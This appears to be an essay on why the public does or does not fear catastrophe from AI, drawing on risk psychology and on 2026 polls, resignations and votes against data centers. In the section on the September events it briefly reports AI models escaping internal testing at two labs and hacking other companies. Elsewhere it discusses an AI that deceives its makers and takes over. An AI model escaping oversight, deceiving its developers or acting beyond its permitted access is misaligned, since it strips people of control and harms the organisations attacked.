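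Yudkowsky points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. An alarm still gets people out of the building because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He argues that nothing will do the same for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual work, because people can always dispute what an advance means. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, observers could conclude that chess was easier than it had seemed. Yudkowsky expects such disputes to continue until artificial general intelligence is almost here.

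In Weber's account, people feel too little worry, but people in the smoke-filled room experiment may have felt uneasy and hidden it. If people hide worry about AI in the same way, they should admit more of it in a private survey than they show in public, and they should underestimate how worried others are. People underestimate each other's willingness to pay for climate action, which makes this plausible.

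However, the essay is mostly about when researchers should start working on AI safety, and it is less convincing about the public. Climate change has had no fire alarm either, yet nearly half of Americans worry about it a great deal. One reader also objected that people obey fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. If so, governments could agree in advance on how to respond to particular AI developments, and it would then matter less whether everyone interpreted those developments the same way.

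### Harmless experience

Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, but many people use chatbots every day and usually come to no harm. The simple learning rule for floods predicts that each harmless conversation will weaken the impression left by a warning, and so that frequent users will worry less than people who have only read about AI.

The affect heuristic suggests the same, since a person who likes what a chatbot does for her should judge it less dangerous. Small failures might even reduce concern. If chatbots' mistakes are mostly invented references and bad recipes, users may treat these as the worst that AI can do, much as residents of a flood plain treat the last flood as the worst that can happen.

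Warnings about advanced AI are mainly about systems more capable than today's, so a user who relies on her own experience is judging those systems by different ones. Using chatbots may also show her how quickly they are improving. A translator who watches each new model make fewer mistakes could become worried without having had an accident. Whether experience calms people depends on whether they generalise from the lack of harm or from the progress, and experiments with fixed decks of cards can't settle which they do.

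### Persuasion by description

People can't experience an AI catastrophe in advance, so they have to learn about it from descriptions. These may still alarm them, because people in the experiments on gambles tended to give rare outcomes more weight when they read the odds than when they learned them from experience.

Describing a risk can at least change people's beliefs about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the answers of 89 people before and after an event at Harvard University. Their estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI rose by an average of 6 percentage points: 29 people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them, and 54 did not change them. People who knew the subject well and people who did not gave similar estimates before the event, but the less familiar people gave higher ones afterwards. People who choose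 to attend such an event may be unusually open to persuasion, and people can raise their estimates without becoming more worried.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) examined the gap between people's beliefs about human extinction from any cause and the priority they give it. The median American in their surveys put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant at 15%. They cite a survey of 80 specialists in extinction risk whose median estimate was 6%. By that standard, the public did not underestimate the risk, contrary to what Yudkowsky suggested. However, the samples were small, and answers depend heavily on how such questions are worded. In an earlier study, only 3.1% of participants gave a time frame of 100 years or less for human extinction.

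When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction on its own, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. Another group ranked eight issues and placed extinction sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Public opinion on climate change shows the same combination of high concern and low salience.

Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities in an experiment with 1,000 Americans. They asked half the participants an extra question about how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This made extinction seem larger by comparison, and lowered from 20% to 9.5% the median probability at which people said preventing extinction should come first. But the question made no detectable difference to how people divided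 limited resources between preventing extinction and five other issues. On a scale from −3 to +3, where positive scores favoured preventing extinction, the average was 0.54 without the extra question and 0.64 with it. A short course in multiplying probabilities by consequences did not change priorities either.

These results fit the view that numbers alone do little to move people. On that view, a researcher who raises her estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 5% to 20% may change what people believe without changing what they want done. But people might also think they owe more to patients who are ill now. Feeling helpless is a less likely reason, since 92% of one American sample thought humanity could reduce the risk of extinction.

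People also react less to extinction than those who see it as a special case would like. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, 2019) describes a study in which participants compared no catastrophe, the death of 80% of humanity and the death of everyone. A large majority thought the loss of the first 80% of humanity made more difference than the loss of the last 20%. Significantly more people chose the last 20% after being reminded that humanity can recover from the smaller catastrophe but not from the larger one. Without such a reminder, people may hear a warning of extinction as a warning of a very large disaster, which could still alarm them a good deal.

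### Rapid change and remote harm

AI progress should be easier to notice than warming because it is faster. If people compare the present with a few years ago, a technology that changes a lot in that time will keep surprising them, whereas each summer feels much like the last few. But people can also get used to advances in AI. Yudkowsky mentions an old complaint that people stop calling something AI as soon as it works. Someone who was amazed by a chatbot one year and irritated by its mistakes the next has shifted her baseline. If people judge change this way, their attention should last as long as progress stays fast and fade within a few years if it slows.

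An AI catastrophe may seem remote even when the technology does not. DW, the German broadcaster, reports research finding that the end of the world felt "distant and abstract" to most people, but "personal and imminent" to one American in three. Those who expected it in their lifetimes also saw climate change, pandemics and AI as more severe risks, and were more willing to support costly action. Their concern about AI may reflect a general expectation of doom more than anything particular to AI.

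In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made unfamiliar dangers feel closer by having people write stories about how an event would affect their own lives, while an AI system suggested details. In one experiment, with 894 participants, the event was a cyberattack on satellites. People who wrote about it felt closer to the risk than people who read an expert's story (by 0.38 standard deviations) and supported protective policies more (by 0.54). In the other, with 1,007 participants, the event was a 14-month wait to see a medical specialist because the government had cut funds for training. Closeness rose by almost as much, 0.36, but support for science funding rose by only 0.16.

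The effects tended to be larger among people who knew less about the subject. A personal story about an AI catastrophe might therefore change many minds while the idea is unfamiliar and fewer once people have taken sides. The comparison between the two experiments is rough, because Ashkinaze and colleagues measured attitudes with different questions in each. Even so, the first step worked in both, so people's sense of remoteness can change.

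According to the University of Zurich, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that warnings about extinction did not reduce concern about the harm AI does now. If worry is a limited resource, such warnings should reduce that concern.

### A machine with aims

A takeover by an AI system that deceives its makers could be intentional, immoral, imminent and instantaneous. Gilbert thought global warming lacks all four of these features. People can picture such a system as an agent with goals, but it is hard to picture carbon dioxide that way. If Gilbert is right, the comparison with climate change fails because its second premise doesn't hold for an AI takeover, and warnings of one should frighten people easily.

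There is some evidence that seeing AI as an agent makes people distrust it. *Suspicious of AI?* (2025) reports that people who perceive AI as more autonomous are more likely to hold conspiracy beliefs about it. But this suspicion is different from fear of extinction, and people who already distrust a technology may be more willing to believe that it acts on its own.

People who see a chatbot as a tool can still find an enemy in whoever uses or sells it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked experts to choose the three AI risks that concerned them most over the next five years. They most often chose weapons and cyberattacks, followed by the centralization of power, and both usually involve people who want to harm or dominate others. If a developer carelessly loses control of a system, the public can accuse the developer of negligence, which seems to provoke almost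 as much outrage as malice. A handful of companies build the most capable systems, so the culprits are also easier to name than the billions of people who burn fuel.

### AI on the map of hazards

Slovic's map of hazards leads to a similar prediction. The feared AI catastrophe is uncontrollable, fatal and worldwide, so it should rank high on dread. It is also new and poorly understood, so it should rank high on unknown risk. Someone who took the warnings at face value would place AI near nuclear weapons on the map.

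But a person who rates "artificial intelligence" may be thinking about a chatbot that helps with homework. *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk* (2026) uses the psychometric approach to study which tasks people would give to AI, and cautions that people may not see AI as a hazard. As with climate change, the prediction depends on what the rater pictures, and people can picture very different things when they think of AI.

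Newer research also casts doubt on the map's two dimensions. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including AI, on nine standard scales. The ratings predicted about 82% of the variation in how risky people considered each source. But most of the pattern came from a single dimension resembling dread, and how new or unknown a risk seemed was at least as closely related to that dimension as to the second one. Novelty may therefore not have a separate effect that adds to that of dread.

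Control complicates the case of AI even more. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) found that catastrophic impact, fatal consequences and dread consistently went together, but that lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor for half of the risks. So a person may agree that nobody can control where AI is going without dreading it, which is how many people feel about the stock market.

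The claim that experts worry more than the public is also harder to support for AI than for climate change. When surveyed about the same possible developments in AI, experts considered them more likely than the public did, but less risky and more useful. This is the opposite of the gap Weber described and of what Wiener predicts for rare catastrophes. But specialists in extinction risk might well differ from AI experts in general, and the surveys covered many developments that would not be catastrophic.

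Even experts on AI risk disagree about which risks matter most. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* drew on 272 experts, who each picked their three top concerns from 24 risks. If they had picked at random, about 12.5% of them would have chosen any given risk. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was picked by 26.8%. An analyst who compares the public's views with those of "the experts" therefore has to specify which experts and which risk.

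### The case for expecting too much alarm

Psychology also supports the opposite argument, that people are likely to overestimate the danger from AI and demand too much protection. An AI catastrophe would be new and dreadful, and films have depicted one vividly. People who can picture a disaster may hardly care whether its probability is 1% or 10%, and they tend to give too much weight to rare events that they read about.

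The sociologist James Hughes raised a related concern in his talk "Avoiding Millennialist Cognitive Biases" at the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference (2008) in Oxford. Millennialism is the expectation that the present world will soon end or be transformed, and Hughes thought it was found across cultures. If people are prone to such expectations, some of the fear of AI may be an old belief applied to AI.

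Yudkowsky's own chapter contains some of the best evidence for this side. He describes an experiment in which one group of professional analysts estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland, and gave a higher figure, even though two events can't be more likely together than either is alone. The extra detail made the story more believable. Similarly, a detailed account of how an AI system escapes from a laboratory could seem more likely than the bare claim that one might escape. Yudkowsky points out that adding detail to reassurances has the same effect.

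He also notes that people overestimate the chance that a whole series of events will occur, and underestimate the chance that at least one of several will. Suppose a catastrophe requires seven independent steps, each with a probability of 90%. Its probability is

0.9^7 ≈ 48%,

and people will tend to guess higher. Now suppose instead that there are seven independent routes to catastrophe, each with a probability of 10%. The chance of at least one is

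1 − 0.9^7 ≈ 52%,

and people will tend to guess lower. The same research predicts too much fear in one case and too little in the other. Which case is closer to the truth depends on how AI works and how people use it, and psychologists have no special knowledge of either.

The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman observes that people trying to raise concern about climate change and AI assume voters would give these issues greater priority if they understood the potential damage. People trying to reduce fear of terrorism and nuclear power assume voters would care less if they understood the risks. Both groups think the public has misjudged a danger, and both can cite many of the same psychologists. For instance, the ease of recalling examples can explain calm about AI, because there has been no catastrophe to recall, or fear of it, because people remember films about dangerous AI. Unless psychologists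 predict beforehand which effect will be stronger, they can explain either result afterwards.

### What public feeling reveals about the risk

If people's feelings follow vividness and experience, those feelings are weak evidence of how large the danger is. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk from AI is large, and an 80% chance that the public will be calm whether the risk is large or small. If she then learns that the public is calm, her estimate should stay at 10%. It should also stay there if she learns that the public is alarmed, because alarm has the same 20% chance in both cases.

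Public calm would be evidence that a risk is small if people were less likely to stay calm about large risks. If the public had a 40% chance of staying calm about a large risk and an 80% chance of staying calm about a small one, an observer who put the probability of a large risk at 10% should lower it to about 5% on finding the public calm. Public reactions could differ in this way if people listened to specialists who had examined the evidence, but then the observer would learn more by examining it herself.

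Anyone applying the climate explanations to AI would need to treat the specialists' numbers with care. In an essay, Yudkowsky describes a 2017 survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people within 121 years. Others, asked the same about every task instead of every occupation, said 44 years. According to a reader of the essay, the first group had just answered a series of questions about particular occupations, which may have led them to give a later date. Climate scientists can check their forecasts against decades of temperature records, so their forecasts are a firmer standard for judging whether the public underestimates the danger.

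Public opinion can still test the explanations themselves. The table sets out what each predicts about AI and what would count against it.

| Explanation | Prediction about AI | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless experience reassures people | Worry falls as people use chatbots more | Frequent users worry as much as other people, or more |
| Abstract warnings do not move people | Many accept a serious risk but rank AI low among national problems | AI ranks near the top without a disaster |
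| People hide worry to avoid looking foolish | People think others are less worried than they are | People guess others' worry accurately |
| Novelty and dread cause alarm | Worry starts high and falls as AI becomes familiar | Worry grows with familiarity |
| An agent with aims frightens people | Those who think AI has its own aims worry more than those who see a tool | The two groups worry equally |
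| People follow elite cues | A party gap opens when party leaders disagree about AI | Voters stay close together although their leaders disagree |

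## How the public has responded to warnings about AI

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most capable systems. The statement described no particular disaster and gave ordinary readers nothing to do, so it should have left people calm if abstract warnings generally do.

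### Concern and priority before September 2026

Many Americans already thought AI was dangerous. Two weeks before the statement, Reuters and Ipsos published a poll in which 61% said AI posed risks to humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity.

As with climate change, many people express concern about AI when a pollster raises the subject, but far fewer bring it up themselves. When a British survey asked people for likely causes of human extinction without suggesting any, about 9% named AI.

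Since 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned jumped from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, which accounts for almost all of the rise since 2021. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post, reports a rise from 37% in 2021 to 52% in mid-2026 but wrongly calls it steady. ChatGPT was spreading rapidly between December 2022 and August 2023, so the extinction statement may have had little to do with the jump.

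In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. That is hard to reconcile with the surveys by Coleman and colleagues, in which the median American put the chance of human extinction this century, from any cause, at 5%. The samples were different, and the Yahoo question had no time limit. People may also call something "somewhat likely" without meaning that it will probably happen.

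AI ranked low among the problems people wanted politicians to discuss. In July 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters to name, in their own words, the one issue they most wanted candidates for Congress to talk about. In their answers, 29% named an economic issue and fewer than 4% named AI. SmarterArticles also cites a Gallup survey from March in which AI was not among 16 national worries, but Gallup chose the list, so respondents could not pick AI.

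Few people took action specifically against the danger of extinction from AI. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. According to the newsletter *Measuring Automation and Superintelligence*, more than 50,000 people signed it, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from the left and the right. In February 2026, about 300 people marched past the London offices of several AI companies, in what the campaign group PauseAI called the largest protest ever specifically about AI safety.

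### Which warnings persuade people

Extinction may be a poor subject for a campaign. Trippenbach and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that extinction was the weakest theme and that jobs and children were the strongest. They work for groups that want to mobilise the public, so they have a practical interest in finding messages that succeed. The result fits the view that people respond more to harms they can picture happening to their own families. It may also reflect how believable each message was, because a parent can accept that a chatbot could harm her child without a theory of superintelligence.

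Some critics of the extinction warnings feared that talk of a distant catastrophe would distract people from the harm AI does now. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), with three experiments and over 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which already worried them more than catastrophe did.

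This is evidence against the idea that people have a finite pool of worry. In one respect it is better evidence than the pandemic surveys, because the researchers randomly assigned which threat each participant read about. But a few headlines may not frighten people enough to exhaust the pool. The researchers also asked about each harm directly, so they could not have detected a drop in attention, which a politician or newspaper editor might notice first.

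### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives in a race to build superintelligence. His posts reached 100 million people, according to the Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before. Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that this time, important staff who were still at Anthropic publicly agreed. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger replied that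 Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet for superintelligence. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. According to the newsletter The Rundown AI, he added that today's models were low risk and that the danger lay in AI that improves itself.

*Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a week in which public attention to AI risk surged. Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower gains in AI capabilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all endorsed the idea. President Trump told reporters that he was not concerned about extinction and was worried about losing the AI race.

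Yudkowsky had argued that nothing would serve as a fire alarm for advanced AI, because people could always dispute what an advance meant. The events of September resembled an alarm in one way, because they gave worried people less reason to fear looking foolish. A company's own head of alignment research had agreed with the warning in front of millions of people. But the danger itself remained open to dispute. The technology news site SiliconANGLE reports that many industry observers expressed alarm while others voiced doubts.

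People were also reacting to real incidents, not only to a description of a future danger. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* recounts how, in July, AI models escaped from internal testing at the two companies and hacked other companies. These incidents were far from catastrophic, but they gave the public an example of AI systems doing something their makers did not want. The surge in attention therefore doesn't clearly show that a warning alone can cause alarm.

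### What the September polls measured

Several pollsters questioned Americans in the following three weeks. Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico, and the results appear in Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) and Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,202 adults. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults, and Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) describes that survey.

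| Pollster and dates | What people were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, 13–15 September | The risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate, 22% very small or none |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat, 14% not so concerned, 11% not at all |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | Which is more concerning, people using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents harming it | 52% people, 33% AI agents |
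| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | The pace of AI development in the United States | 64% too quick, about 25% right, 8% too slow |

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reports that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. They were optimistic about scientific advances from AI but concerned about jobs.

These figures don't show that fear of AI rose, because the two questions set different thresholds. SmarterArticles reports a rise on the basis that 53% of Americans expected AI to destroy humanity in October 2025 and 63% saw at least a moderate risk of it after Coxon resigned. But someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of disaster could reasonably call that a moderate risk and still say that disaster is unlikely, so the same people could have given both sets of answers on the same day.

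Wording also affects how many people seem to want AI development to stop. When Politico offered a choice between pausing, because AI is already "good enough", and continuing for the sake of the benefits, 48% chose to pause and 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. The polls show that most Americans do not want AI companies to carry on at full speed, but not that half the country supports a halt.

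In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% favoured making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) adds that 81% put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of AI, while 14% did the reverse. A question like this is supposed to make people weigh safety against a drawback, but slower development isn't a drawback to people who already think AI is moving too fast, as most do.

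#### Questions that pollsters repeated

Quinnipiac asked in March and again in late September whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives. In September, 53% expected more harm and 34% more good, little changed from March, even though between the two polls AI companies' own staff had given some of their most dramatic warnings ever.

That is a reason to doubt that September made people gloomier about AI in general. As with climate change early in the pandemic, attention may have changed much more than attitudes. Fear of extinction could still have risen, because a person can come to believe that AI may kill everyone in ten years without changing her view of how it affects her working day.

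YouGov has asked more than once about concern that AI will end humanity, which is closer to the subject of the warnings. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If liberals, moderates and conservatives each made up a third of the public and moderates had not changed, overall concern would have risen by only 6 points. Three years of news and new products could also have changed people's views, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of Coxon's resignation.

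#### People or machines

Given the choice, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm than about an AI system pursuing aims of its own. This bears on Gilbert's claim that the mind responds most to enemies with intentions. Terrorists and hostile governments are familiar enemies, but an AI system with its own aims is not, and some people may doubt that it could have aims at all.

They may also have judged it the more probable threat. Many experts do too, since specialists most often picked weapons and cyberattacks as their main concerns about AI. And the question made respondents name one threat even if they were very afraid of both, so the 33% who chose AI agents are not the only people who fear them.

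### AI in the midterm elections

The United States held congressional elections on 3 November, eight weeks after Coxon resigned. The elections gave pollsters a reason to ask how much AI mattered compared with other issues. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) collects results from AP-NORC and Gallup. Lange's *Nine things on US voters' minds ahead of midterm elections* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,765 adults from the last days of the campaign.

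| Pollster and dates | What people were asked | AI | Another issue, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 6–12 July | The one issue candidates should discuss, in the voter's own words | Under 4% | Economy, 29% |
| AP-NORC, 8–12 October | Whether each issue is among the most important to their vote | 35% | Economy, 85% |
| Gallup, 1–19 October | Whether each issue is extremely important to their vote | 30% (building data centers) | Iran, 47% |
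| Reuters/Ipsos, 29 October–2 November | Whether limiting data centers is very important or the most important issue | 42% | Keeping transgender girls and women out of women's sports, 38% |

The large apparent rise in salience from July to October probably comes mostly from how the questions were asked, so these rows are not good evidence of a trend. In July, Pew let voters give only one answer, which they had to think of themselves. In October, pollsters named AI as an issue and let voters call many issues important.

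AI ranked well behind the economy, the cost of living (84%), health care (69%) and the war with Iran (64%) in the AP-NORC poll. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) also puts the economy, health care and the war at the top of Gallup's list. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that 84% of registered voters called the economy very important. In late September, 73% of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival from AI. Two weeks later, about half that share counted AI in any form among the issues that mattered most to their vote.

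The gap between worry and priority was similar for climate change. One explanation for both is that urgent problems displace slow or uncertain ones. Fuel prices had surged since the war began in February, and 49% of Americans told Reuters and Ipsos that their household finances had worsened since January 2025. Voters can fear extinction and still want to hear about their bills first. They may also see no candidate to vote for on the issue. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 39% said neither could do a good job, more than chose either party.

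Even so, 35% is a lot for an issue that hardly featured in earlier elections. The figure doesn't show whether those voters were thinking of extinction, jobs, children's use of chatbots, the price of electricity or something else about AI. The October and November polls also don't show whether the fears of September lasted, because questions about voting measure priority rather than fear, and two of the three were about data centers.

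### The votes against data centers

People did act against AI, mostly by opposing the data centers that run it. Protests took place across the United States in July, two months before Coxon resigned. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 72% of Americans opposed having an AI data center in their community and 21% supported one. On election day, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centers, by CNBC's count. They sided against the data centers in nearly every one, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

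Voters' stated reasons for opposing data centers had little to do with extinction. The news organisation Capital B lists utility bills, water use and air pollution in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). In *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states*, Garekar (2026) found voters in Pennsylvania and elsewhere angry about rising utility costs and afraid for their jobs. PBS News reports in *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) that concern about AI's effect on the environment had grown over the previous year.

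Several of the psychological explanations would predict this. A data center is a large building at a known address. Its neighbours can see and hear it, and they can check their electricity bills for its effect. Tamilla Triantoro, who studies business analytics at Quinnipiac, said that AI "faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address". A data center also has an owner whom people can blame. In an advertisement, Paige Cognetti, a Democrat running for Congress in Pennsylvania, reminded voters of big companies that had "left us with their mess to clean up".

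But the two threats also have different remedies. A town can refuse a building permit, and a few thousand votes can decide the matter. Stopping superintelligence is not something a town can do, and Coxon thought it might require a temporary ban on improving AI models and coordination to prevent a global race. According to Witte's account of fear appeals, people act when they think a response will work and that they can carry it out. Voters might therefore act only on a higher electricity bill, even if they fear extinction more.

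Campaign arguments don't reveal every voter's motive. Someone who fears superintelligence may vote against a local data center because it is the only thing she can do, then cite the water supply to persuade her neighbours. Pollsters could find out how common this is by asking people how they voted and how much they fear extinction from AI. If neighbours with similar utility bills voted the same way regardless of that fear, the votes would be a response to local harm alone.

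SmarterArticles concludes from the London march and the lack of boycotts that "nothing happened" after September. The march is weak evidence, because it took place more than six months before the resignation. People also seldom build a mass movement in a month. The stronger evidence is that when many Americans organised around AI, in July and again in November, they did so over its local harms.

### How the predictions fared

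Most Americans say they are concerned about AI's risk to human survival, but before the election AI came well behind prices, health care and war among national problems. So far, this matches what the psychology of abstract warnings predicted, but it also fits the simpler view that voters put their immediate needs first.

The prediction that worry about AI would start high and fade with familiarity has fit the evidence poorly. By mid-2026, ChatGPT had been available for more than three years, yet the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI was the same as in 2023. Fear of extinction had grown among liberals. People did not get used to AI as they do to warm winters, perhaps because the technology kept changing.

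Harmless experience does not seem to have reassured people much either. In the Yahoo survey, 85% of chatbot users found chatbots at least somewhat helpful, yet most people in the same population thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. The published totals don't show how much the two groups overlap, but comparing age groups gives a rough check on whether using AI calms people. Young adults use AI the most, according to AP-NORC, so we would expect them to be calmer if it did. But in Pew's 2026 survey, 55% of Americans under 30 were more concerned than excited, slightly above the figure for all adults and the first majority in that age group. However, young adults also have more of their working lives ahead of them, so fear for their jobs could hide a calming effect.

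People have kept using AI despite their worries. In late September, 21% of adults told AP-NORC that they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot. People can sincerely worry about AI and still use it, since one person giving up a chatbot does not slow the race between companies.

The evidence on elite cues is mixed. Liberals and conservatives were almost equally concerned in 2023, but a gap has since opened. Trump dismissed the fears, while Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, proposed a ban on superintelligence. But conservatives' concern hardly fell, and the gap remains far smaller than the one on climate change. In the Politico poll, 60% of people who had voted for Trump in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 70% of those who had voted for Kamala Harris. Equal shares of each group were almost certain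 that it would. They differed more over a pause, which 44% of Trump voters and 58% of Harris voters favoured. AI company leaders may have blurred the party cues by endorsing the warnings. About half of Americans thought these leaders believed what they said, while 26% suspected marketing.

Two of the predictions remain untested. To find out whether people hide their worry, pollsters would have to ask them how worried they think others are, as Andre and colleagues did for climate action. The Quinnipiac question about people and AI agents compares two threats, so it doesn't measure whether people who believe AI has aims of its own worry more than people who see it as a tool.

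Most of this evidence comes from the United States, where people are unusually worried about AI. In Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with a median of 34% across 25 countries and 16% in South Korea. Human extinction would kill Americans and South Koreans alike, so the nature of the hazard cannot explain a difference that large.
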